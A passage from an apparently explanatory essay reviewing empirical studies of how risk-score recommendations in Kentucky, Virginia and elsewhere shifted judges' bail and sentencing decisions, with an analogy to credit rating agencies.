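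Albright then estimated that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases, using the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because less than three months of the data come from before the law.

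A rational judge who already knew the risk level should have learned nothing about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point to the legislature. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The data fit this explanation, but the evidence that judges weren't responding to new information is stronger than the evidence that they feared blame. Some judges may have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or to avoid having to give a reason.

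If Albright is right, the recommendation changed the judge's threshold instead of her posterior. The p/T ceiling and the number of bits needed to induce an action are both calculated for a fixed threshold, so neither limits this kind of influence. An answer that conveys no information about the case can still change the decision if it changes who takes the blame.

### A box on the sentencing form

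A recommendation can also change which sentences a judge can give without a written explanation. In Virginia, sentencing guidelines give a range for each crime, and a judge who goes outside it must explain why in writing. In 2002 the state added a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes such as theft and fraud. If someone scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the form recommended an alternative to jail or prison, and the judge could choose one without departing from the guidelines.

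*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people just below the risk-score cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

Across all nonviolent cases, the new score had no net effect on incarceration because judges became more lenient toward low scorers and harsher toward high scorers. A jump at a cut-off can't show the net effect, since it measures only the difference between borderline cases on the two sides. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

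Judges could understand the score and still have a reason to depart from it. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas the actual increase was 4 points. Someone who measured the judges' loss by reoffending alone would count this leniency as a mistake, although it may have been what the judges wanted. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

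For sex offenses, Virginia used a different score that could only make the guidelines harsher. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. People just above a cut-off got sentences 34% longer than people just below it, as the designers intended. But average sentences for sex offenses fell after the state introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack for lenient sentences. The designers' gain was negative by the second measure of influence, despite the jump in sentences at the cut-off.

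### Advisors with a stake in the decision

Of these advisors, the Kentucky legislature most clearly had a stake in the decisions, since it wanted fewer people in jail. About 90% of defendants scored below the cutoff it chose, while judges had previously waived money bail for only 32%. A cutoff that matched existing practice would have been about 4 points instead of 14, so the higher cutoff let the legislature use the same risk scores to press for much more leniency.

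The 15-point rise closed at most 22% of the gap between the judges' earlier practice and full compliance. The effect on releases from jail was smaller, presumably in part because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points.

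Albright also cites work by David Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which decides whether to detain immigrants. The agency's release rate fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the change in recommendations alone.

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the credit rating agencies that grade them, which gives the agencies a stake in the grades. Some investment funds are not allowed to hold bonds below a certain grade. If a downgrade forces such a fund to sell, the agency has changed the fund's decision without persuading anyone. If the bond's price then fell, the drop would reflect the rule as well as any change in investors' beliefs. Limiting the agency to fewer grades wouldn't remove the rule's effect.

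The court tools added up points by a fixed formula, so two people with the same recorded facts got the same score. None varied its answers from case to case to serve a hidden aim. People could also learn how useful the answers were, and judges in Virginia seem to have used the risk score less over time. The results are therefore better evidence of how professionals treat an ordinary tool than of how far a capable advisor could steer them.

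Overall figures can hide the influence of even an ordinary tool. In Dane County, judges required cash bail from 25.2% of defendants when they didn't see the Public Safety Assessment and 25.6% when they did, although its recommendations changed which defendants had to pay.
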